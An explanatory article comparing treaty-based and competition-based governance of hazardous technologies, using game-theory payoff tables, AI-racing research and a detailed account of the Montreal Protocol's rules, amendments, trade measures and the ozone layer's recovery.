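# Treaties versus competition in governing hazardous technologies, from ozone chemicals and weapons to frontier AI

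## What does it mean to govern a hazardous technology by treaty or by competition?

Some technologies reward whoever develops them and put part of the danger on everyone else. A company that sold chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants kept the revenue, while the thinner ozone layer exposed people in every country to more ultraviolet radiation. A state that builds nuclear weapons gains security, or believes that it does, but its neighbours face a greater risk of war. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may earn large profits or give their country a military advantage, but if they lost control of a system, the damage could spread far beyond that country. In each case the developer weighs all of its gain against only part of the harm, so it tends to go further than the world as a whole would choose. A government can correct this by law within its own country, but no government has authority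 over all countries.

States can govern a hazardous technology in two broad ways. Treaty-based governance uses mutual, legally binding limits that states accept and can check to contain the hazard. Competition-based governance relies on rivalry between states or firms instead. Treaties have their own body of law and several decades of scholarship behind them. "Competition-based governance" is a convenient label rather than an established doctrine, and it covers policies whose supporters often disagree with one another.

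A state can try to keep a lead, on the theory that a careful or friendly power should reach a dangerous capability first. It can deter a rival by threatening losses greater than any gain the rival could expect. It can deny rivals key inputs, such as advanced computer chips or equipment for enriching uranium. Governments can also leave firms to compete on safety, in the hope that customers, insurers and investors will abandon a company whose products are dangerous.

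Racing is only one form of competition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its main aim in AI development is to get there before others. The paper defines AGI as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A racing state has reason both to speed up its own work and to slow down its competitors. The paper does not count mutual deterrence as racing, because deterrence slows both sides.

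Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that developers use to train a model. It is a total, not a speed, so ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second supply about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they run at full capacity for a hundred days. Regulators care about training compute because computing on that scale takes large sites full of specialised hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that frontier development may continue to need clusters big enough to monitor fairly easily, but they warn that more efficient algorithms could make it harder to detect.

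### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard explanation for why two states that both fear a technology would build it anyway. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Here the players are two states, A and B, and each must either restrain its development of a hazardous technology or race to develop it.

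| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

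Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. If both states are racing, a state that stops lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. A promise of restraint does not help, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. The race argument, which claims that restraint is futile or harmful because a rival will press ahead and win, rests on this logic.

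The game changes if racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lone racer runs a serious risk of an accident that would hurt it too, or because other states would cut off its trade. A now prefers restraint if B restrains (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by doing what the other does, and it has two Nash equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory does not predict which one they will end up in.

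The difference matters a great deal for policy. If we treat the payoffs as real quantities and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then in the coordination game A expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better once p exceeds one half, so anything that makes B's restraint more believable can change the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3p from restraint and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of p, so only a change in the payoffs, not greater trust, can make restraint the better choice.

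Much of the disagreement over AI policy is therefore about which payoff table fits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with nearly the same payoffs (they begin with 2 for mutual racing, not 1). They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that the winner may not get to dominate the loser, and that cooperation has its own benefits. At an intermediate step, they set mutual restraint and racing alone equal at 3 and conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is true only of strict dominance, since racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. By the end, mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0, which makes a coordination game. They also caution that their numbers only rank the outcomes. That ranking is a judgment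 about the world, and it needs support from outside the tables.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar split in a formal model of two firms. Only racing is stable when disaster risk is low, only pacing (slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up) is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. One technology can also involve several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety risks, models the race for capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the coordination game above.

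### How a treaty comes to bind

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states negotiated in 1969 and which took effect in January 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law (official British text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, conventions, protocols, agreements and accords can all be treaties, while some declarations are not binding because the parties meant only to state an aspiration. Even a firmly worded pledge among companies is not a treaty, because companies are not states.

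Once negotiators have settled a text, governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound by the terms when it later ratifies the treaty. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

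Even then the treaty may not be in force. Its text normally sets the condition for that, often a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes requires that particular kinds of state be among them. This condition lets a state ratify early without ending up in the cell of the payoff table where it restrains alone and gets 0, because its duties begin only when enough others have ratified too.

A state that consents to a treaty becomes a party when the treaty enters into force for it. Under the Vienna Convention, it must then perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. When joining, a state may limit its duties with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids this. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that stays out unless that state consents to them. Other states may not force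 it to join, and a treaty is void if a state obtains it through the unlawful threat or use of force.

Parties can also leave a treaty, usually under its own withdrawal clause. If the treaty has no such clause, the convention bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right. A state that leaves on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. After a serious breach of a treaty between two states, the injured side may suspend or end the whole treaty. If the treaty has more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement.

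### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Barrett traces the whole difficulty of governing by treaty to the lack of an enforcer. Two players can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if a third party enforces their bargain, as a court enforces a contract. International courts can put pressure on states, but no institution can compel them to comply. A treaty that is to change behaviour must therefore be self-enforcing, which means that joining and complying must serve each state's own interest.

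A treaty has to overcome free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. The obvious free rider is a state that never joins, but Barrett points to a less visible kind of free riding. Every state with a stake in the matter may join and keep its promises, yet the treaty may still achieve very little because the negotiators set the obligations low enough that nobody was tempted to leave. For the same reason, he is wary of the excellent compliance record of treaties in general, which could mean either that states take their legal duties seriously or that they agree only to what they would have done anyway. Compliance rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a better test is to compare what states did with what they would have done without the treaty.

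The natural remedy for defection is to threaten punishment, but threats work only if they are credible, and punishment usually harms the punisher too. Severe penalties are the least credible, yet states need them when the temptation to defect is greatest. Barrett therefore concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good. He also argues that a punishment strong enough to keep states in a treaty is strong enough to deter smaller violations, because the worst a party can do by cheating is to behave as though it had never joined. This assumes that the other parties can see the violation. They may not if a state can build a weapon in secret, which is why so much in later arms control depends on verification, the collection of evidence that parties are keeping to a treaty.

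A more hopeful argument is that states interact repeatedly. Game theorists have shown that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Barrett thinks this proves less than it seems to, because real governments renegotiate. After a violation, the cheat and its victims may all prefer to resume cooperating rather than keep punishing each other, and a state that expects this has less to fear from cheating. With three or more players, the possibility of renegotiation may rule out full cooperation. Barrett calls it a "gross error" to treat all such problems as contests between two states when the world has about 190. That simplification is easier to defend for frontier AI, and Roussel and colleagues defend it by arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated.

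When countries can escape a prisoner's dilemma, they do so by changing the payoffs. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries belonged, the rest were better off joining than staying out. Joining therefore came to resemble a coordination game, although cutting production was still a prisoner's dilemma.

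Those trade restrictions also show that real regimes don't divide neatly into treaties and competition. Excluding outsiders from a market is a tactic of economic rivalry, but here it held a treaty together. Nuclear arms agreements have likewise capped arsenals that both sides kept for deterrence. Firms can also compete within agreed limits, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if breaking an international safety standard hurts a developer more than meeting it, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones. They think deterrence and cooperation might also work together, with deterrence providing time and cooperation making better use of it. But they also think deterrence could create enough hostility to end most cooperation, and they leave open whether states should try it.

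## How did the Montreal Protocol phase out ozone-depleting chemicals?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon releases it, and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone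 over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had finished analysing the aircraft measurements that tied this "ozone hole" to chlorine.

### What the limits count

A government can't easily track every kilogram of refrigerant from the factory to the air. The *Montreal Protocol* avoids the problem by defining consumption as a sum that officials can work out from factory and customs records:

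consumption = production + imports − exports

The Protocol limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tonnes, whether it uses the chemical that year or stores it. A limit on production alone would not require countries that import all their CFCs to cut back, and a limit on consumption alone would let producers keep expanding to supply buyers abroad. The count covers only chemicals in bulk, so the CFCs inside an imported refrigerator do not add to the importing country's total. Parties may subtract any amount they destroy by an approved method and, since a 1990 amendment, any amount used as feedstock, which is entirely used up in making other chemicals.

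Some of these substances do far more damage than others, so the Protocol gives each one a weight, its ozone-depletion potential. This is the ozone loss that a given mass of the chemical causes, divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a weight of 1.0, while CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has 0.8. A party multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its weight and adds up the results.

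Suppose a country consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in the base year. Its calculated level is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes. To cut this by 20 per cent, or 28 weighted tonnes, the country can give up 28 tonnes of CFC-11, 35 tonnes of CFC-113 (35 × 0.8 = 28), or a mixture such as 12 tonnes of CFC-11 and 20 tonnes of CFC-113. If electronics firms can switch solvents cheaply while refrigerator makers still lack a good substitute, most of the early cuts can fall on CFC-113.

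This freedom applies only within each group of chemicals. The 1987 text put five CFCs in one group and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires, in another. Each group had its own limit and schedule. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, so if the two groups had shared one limit, a country could have given up one tonne of it and kept 10 tonnes of CFC-11.

### From a freeze to full phase-out

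The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. This required at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. At first, each party only had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level, starting in July 1989. The deepest cut in the 1987 text was 50 per cent, from July 1998. The parties tightened the schedule twice before that date, in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table gives the main steps for developed countries, with cuts measured from the 1986 level.

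| Text | CFCs in the 1987 group | Halons in the 1987 group |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% cut from July 1993, 50% cut from July 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, phase-out from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, phase-out from 1996 | Phase-out from 1994 |

Under the 1987 text, the country in the example could have kept 70 of its 140 weighted tonnes indefinitely. After Copenhagen, its limit fell to 35 in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from exempted uses.

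Production limits were slightly looser than consumption limits. Under the 1987 schedule, a party could exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 level, rising to 15 per cent at the last step, to supply developing countries or to let producers consolidate. The Protocol also let one party transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined output stayed within their combined limits. A company could close an old plant in one country and run a better one at full capacity elsewhere without raising total world production.

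Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The parties later wrote a separate schedule for them, which froze CFCs in 1999 at the average level of 1995 to 1997 and ended them in 2010.

The parties also added chemicals to the list. In London they added more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen they added methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was adopting as substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs break down more easily in the lower atmosphere, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. The most common one, HCFC-22, has a weight of only 0.055, so 100 tonnes of it count as 5.5 tonnes. The parties let industry use HCFCs to get off CFCs quickly and scheduled the phase-out of HCFCs for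 later. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Ozone Secretariat) now has a separate article for each of ten families of chemicals, from Article 2A on CFCs to Article 2J on hydrofluorocarbons.

### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol provides two ways of changing its rules, so that not every change to the schedule needs to be ratified. Otherwise, the cuts agreed in 1990 and 1992 might have been delayed for years while parliaments considered them.

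An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical that the treaty already covers, or corrects its ozone-depletion weight. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, they can vote. Under the 1990 rules, a proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The original rule instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest consumers more power to block a change. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, and binds even those that voted against it.

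Each state agreed to this procedure when it joined. A state that cannot accept an adjustment may withdraw from the Protocol with a year's notice, once it has been subject to the controls for four years. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the voting rule still matters because a government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. London and Copenhagen each produced both adjustments and amendments. The earlier end date for CFCs was an adjustment and applied to every party, while the controls on methyl chloroform and HCFCs were added by amendment and applied to each country only once it ratified. Later adjustments to those controls bind only states that have ratified the relevant amendment. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to move up the HCFC phase-out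 to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances after those dates for servicing existing equipment.

### The assessment panels

The parties could tighten the schedule so often partly because the treaty gave them regular evidence about whether the controls were strict enough. Article 6 requires them to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel on how ultraviolet radiation affects people, crops and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel on whether industry has workable substitutes and what they cost. The Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2023) combines the three panels' most recent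 full set of findings.

The panels cannot change limits, but they give every government the same account of the problem, which makes it harder for a delegation to defend a weak schedule with its own estimate of the damage or the cost. Hundreds of experts contribute to the scientific report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), one of the agencies behind the report. The work is slow. On NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition, the first rough drafts were due in April 2025 and outside scientists reviewed two later drafts. The panel then met in Geneva in July 2026 to settle the executive summary, with the full report due at the end of the year.

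### Exemptions for essential and critical uses

The parties agreed in Copenhagen to exempt essential uses from a complete ban on production. Under the test in the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, a collection of the treaty text and the parties' early decisions, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. Even then, a party may produce the chemical only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit emissions and cannot get enough from existing or recycled stocks.

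A country can't exempt itself. Its government must nominate the use and the quantity, the technology panel examines the request, and all the parties decide together. For 1994, the first year of the halon phase-out, the parties decided that developed countries needed no new halon production, because alternatives and recycled stocks would be enough. They did allow CFCs for asthma inhalers, because patients could not safely give these up before regulators had approved replacements, and methyl chloroform for making the Space Shuttle's rocket motors.

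The test for exempting methyl bromide is looser. A party can claim a "critical use" if losing the pesticide would cause significant market disruption and growers have no feasible alternative. Developed countries were supposed to end ordinary use in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 baseline. Those exemptions shrank in later years. The two cases suggest that the wording of an exemption matters about as much as the date of the ban, since growers had far more room to argue over "market disruption" than makers of fire extinguishers had over "necessary for health or safety."

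### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol's success had thus helped to create a climate problem, and at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, the parties agreed to extend the ozone treaty to cover HFCs.

The amendment keeps the same accounting but changes the weights, multiplying each HFC by its global warming potential, which is the warming a given mass causes over a hundred years compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, has a weight of 1,430 and HFC-32 has a weight of 675, so cutting one tonne of HFC-134a counts as much as cutting about 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32.

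The amendment requires a phase-down but allows some use to continue. Most developed countries had to cut consumption by 10 per cent from 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent from 2036. Most developing countries froze their consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent from 2045. A smaller group, including India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, must freeze consumption in 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent from 2047. Each group measures its cuts from its own base years.

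Because HFCs were new to the treaty, this change required an amendment. It took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. According to a media release republished by Carbon News, the amendment had 164 ratifications, while the Protocol itself had universal membership.

Estimates of the benefit vary with what they include. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 scientific assessment's estimate of 0.3 to 0.5°C of avoided warming by 2100. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, again in Kigali, the head of the Ozone Secretariat gave a figure of up to one degree, which also counts the effect of more energy-efficient cooling equipment that the amendment does not require. The parties also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that is mostly a by-product of making HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions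 than the parties have reported, and scientists have not yet fully explained the difference. The parties responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for more analysis.

### The state of the ozone layer

According to the Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. This means that new supplies for refrigerators, spray cans, foams and most other uses that release the gases have nearly disappeared. Total production may have fallen by less, because the treaty's accounting leaves out feedstock.

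The atmosphere responds much more slowly. CFC-11 stays there for about fifty years on average, so even if all emissions stopped at once, about 55 per cent of the gas would remain thirty years later (e^(−30/50) ≈ 0.55). But emissions continue because old foam and equipment still leak, and illegal production of CFC-11 added to them in the 2010s. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

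The same article gives recovery dates from the 2022 assessment, the latest published in full. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. But *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, an ABC Audio report on The Pulse of NH from November 2026, says the Antarctic hole will recover by the 2070s.

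The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica and helps form the clouds on which ozone-destroying reactions take place. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, about 90 per cent of the record from 2000. Ozone directly above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units in October, while WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) gives 300 as a typical level for the middle latitudes.

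Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. This estimate probably understates the controls' effect, because without them levels would most likely have kept rising after 2000. Barrett's comparison with a world without the treaty requires that higher baseline.

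The feedstock exclusion now threatens to slow the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5 per cent of feedstock chemicals would escape during manufacturing and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that neither assumption held. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's summary of the study, *Repair delayed* (2026). If both figures hold across all the chemicals, emissions are about nineteen times what negotiators would have expected at the 2000 level of use (2.63 × 3.6 ÷ 0.5).

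Reimann and colleagues estimate that at current rates these leaks would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), until about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the leaks, far later than the WMO's projection of 2040 for the world outside the polar regions. The study probably tracks chlorine and bromine, while the WMO date refers to ozone itself, which also responds to changes in the climate. The length of the delay is therefore more informative than the end date. Parties could use their own laws at any time to require factories to leak less. Bringing feedstock under the Protocol's limits would require an amendment to change the treaty's definition of production, and any country that did not ratify it could carry on as before.

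## Why did countries and companies go along with the Montreal Protocol?

Any country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and still benefited from the ozone the others saved. Yet every country eventually joined, and the big producers closed their plants. Scholars disagree about how much of this the treaty caused and how much it only formalized what the main countries and companies already wanted.

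### What the United States expected to gain

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the Protocol would be worth to the United States alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2007), takes the figures from a book by Barrett and gives them in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All parties carry out the Protocol | Only the United States carries it out |
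|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the US | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits came from better health. The EPA expected that, without controls, skin cancer caused by ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and that halving CFC use would reduce this to 200,000. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured deep cuts, while the budget office was sceptical. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and its study helped to settle the argument.

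On these numbers the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The table has no column for the United States staying out while everyone else cuts, so it does not directly show the payoff from free riding. But staying out could have saved the country at most $21 billion, so American cuts were worth making if they prevented more than that in harm. Sunstein concludes that the United States had no incentive to defect. Barrett had earlier counted ozone among the problems that the prisoner's dilemma at least crudely captures. Both can be right, because the payoffs differed from country to country.

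The United States wanted a treaty because its own cuts would mostly have delayed the damage. Forecasters expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 with no controls, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 per cent under the agreement. The forecasts for 2100 were 50, 49 and 1.2 per cent. Acting alone would have made little difference by then because other countries' emissions would have offset the American cuts. Other countries' participation was worth $2,202 billion to the United States, more than its own cuts were worth to it.

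The exact sums deserve little weight because the forecast runs to 2165 and, as Sunstein says, the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good.

The estimated number of deaths avoided depends heavily on the end date. Sunstein, building on a Canadian study, estimates that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide from 1987 to 2060, about a fifteenth of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. The case for the treaty holds even with the smaller number, because avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials came to $459 billion, nearly twice the worldwide cost of $235 billion, excluding any health benefits.

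A more serious objection, made in *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog, is that total national costs and benefits are a poor guide to what a government will do. Daniel Magraw, responding when Sunstein's article was reprinted in 2008, doubted that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method. Britain's behaviour supports the critics. Britons also get skin cancer, so a national calculation should have favoured strict controls, as the American one did, but the British government led the opposition to them. Sunstein attributes this largely to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, and to the foreign exchange that Britain earned from CFC exports.

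### DuPont and the market for substitutes

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs and resisted controls on them for over a decade. In the 1970s one of its senior executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". Even so, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) counts such boycotts among the causes of the treaty's success. They were easy to join, however, because people could give up spray cans much more easily than refrigerators.

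The EPA's ban on most CFC sprays in 1978 left American producers with a smaller market at home, while European firms kept selling. From 1983 the US government asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost Americans little or nothing extra. American industry still objected because it feared further controls would follow.

DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. In March 1988, shortly after a NASA panel had linked CFCs to global ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making them. Sunstein finds the company's reasons unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable and had become bad for DuPont's reputation, and American firms probably expected to do better than foreign rivals at selling replacements. European Community officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes, which would make the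 treaty a way for them to capture the market.

Industry's position shifted as work on substitutes advanced, which gives that suspicion some support. But most of the substitutes cost more than CFCs, and few customers would have paid extra for them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had let its research on substitutes lapse in the early 1980s, when new American rules became less likely. It also warned that an agreement had to include as many countries as possible, or production would move to those outside it. DuPont would have had no need to worry about that if its substitutes had been cheaper than CFCs.

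So the prospect of regulation came first, and the profits from substitutes depended on it. Once firms had invested in substitutes, their interests changed and they pushed for stricter rules. ICI's position changed in the same way, and by 1990 it saw a phase-out as a commercial opportunity. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that, by luck, the companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals were also the best placed to make their replacements, so the treaty opened new markets to them as it closed the old ones.

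### Article 4 and the tipping point

A country with no chemical industry and little skin cancer had much weaker reasons to join, but Article 4 of the Protocol gave it another reason by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. A further ban covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Experts judged this impractical. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if the parties agreed that it met the limits and reported its data.

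A small example shows how a trade ban changes countries' incentives to join a treaty. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and joining costs a country 4 but gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without a trade ban, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Joining changes a country's own payoff by 1 − 4 = −3 whatever the others do, so none joins, even though each would gain 10 − 4 = 6 if all did.

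Now let members stop trading with outsiders, and let each broken trade link cost 1 to the country at either end. If z other countries have joined, the tenth country compares two payoffs:

joining = (z + 1) − 4 − (9 − z) = 2z − 12

staying out = z − z = 0

If a country joins z existing members, it gets the benefit of z + 1 members' cuts, incurs its cost of 4 and loses its links with the 9 − z countries still outside. If it stays out, it benefits from the z members' cuts without incurring that cost, but loses its links with all of them.

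| Other countries already in (z) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

The country breaks even by joining when six others are in, and gains only when at least seven are. If nobody has joined, the first country to join sees its payoff fall from 0 to −12, so no one joining is stable. If everyone has joined, a country that leaves sees its payoff fall from 6 to 0, so full membership is stable too. The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The formulas follow Barrett's 2016 model, as set out in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on his paper.

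The slides also consider a treaty without a trade ban, whose members act only when enough countries have joined to make acting worthwhile. With these numbers, five countries join. Each member gets 5 − 4 = 1, and each of the five outsiders gets 5. Every member would rather be an outsider, but none leaves because the other four would then stop acting. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation under a self-enforcing treaty. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough.

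A tipping point does not guarantee success, because countries have to believe that others will join. Suppose a country thinks that each of the other nine will join with probability p. It then expects 9p others to join, and joining is worthwhile only if 9p is greater than 6, which means p must be greater than two-thirds. If p is one-half, the country expects 4.5 others to join and a loss of 3 if it joins too, so ten cautious countries could all stay out of a treaty that would benefit every one of them.

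An entry-into-force threshold removes most of that risk. If the duties and the trade ban start only after eight countries have ratified, no country can end up with −12. Each of the eight gets 2 as soon as the treaty begins, and the remaining two do better by joining. The Protocol's threshold worked on the same principle. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, credits this combination of a threshold and sanctions with solving both the free-rider problem and the assurance problem, which is each country's need to know that it will not be left to act alone.

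Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Players could vote to make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a shared benefit. In one version a single vote was enough to link the two, and in the other the link required a majority set by the tipping point. Groups tried linking more often in the first version, but they also failed to coordinate more often and did worse overall. According to the paper's theory, linking is also riskier when outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, since the game may then remain a prisoner's dilemma.

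There is some evidence that real governments responded this way. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the refrigerant market open to sellers outside the treaty. The pressure must have varied, though, because a country that exported air conditioners had far more to lose than one that imported a few tonnes of refrigerant a year. The model leaves out this variation by treating all ten countries as identical.

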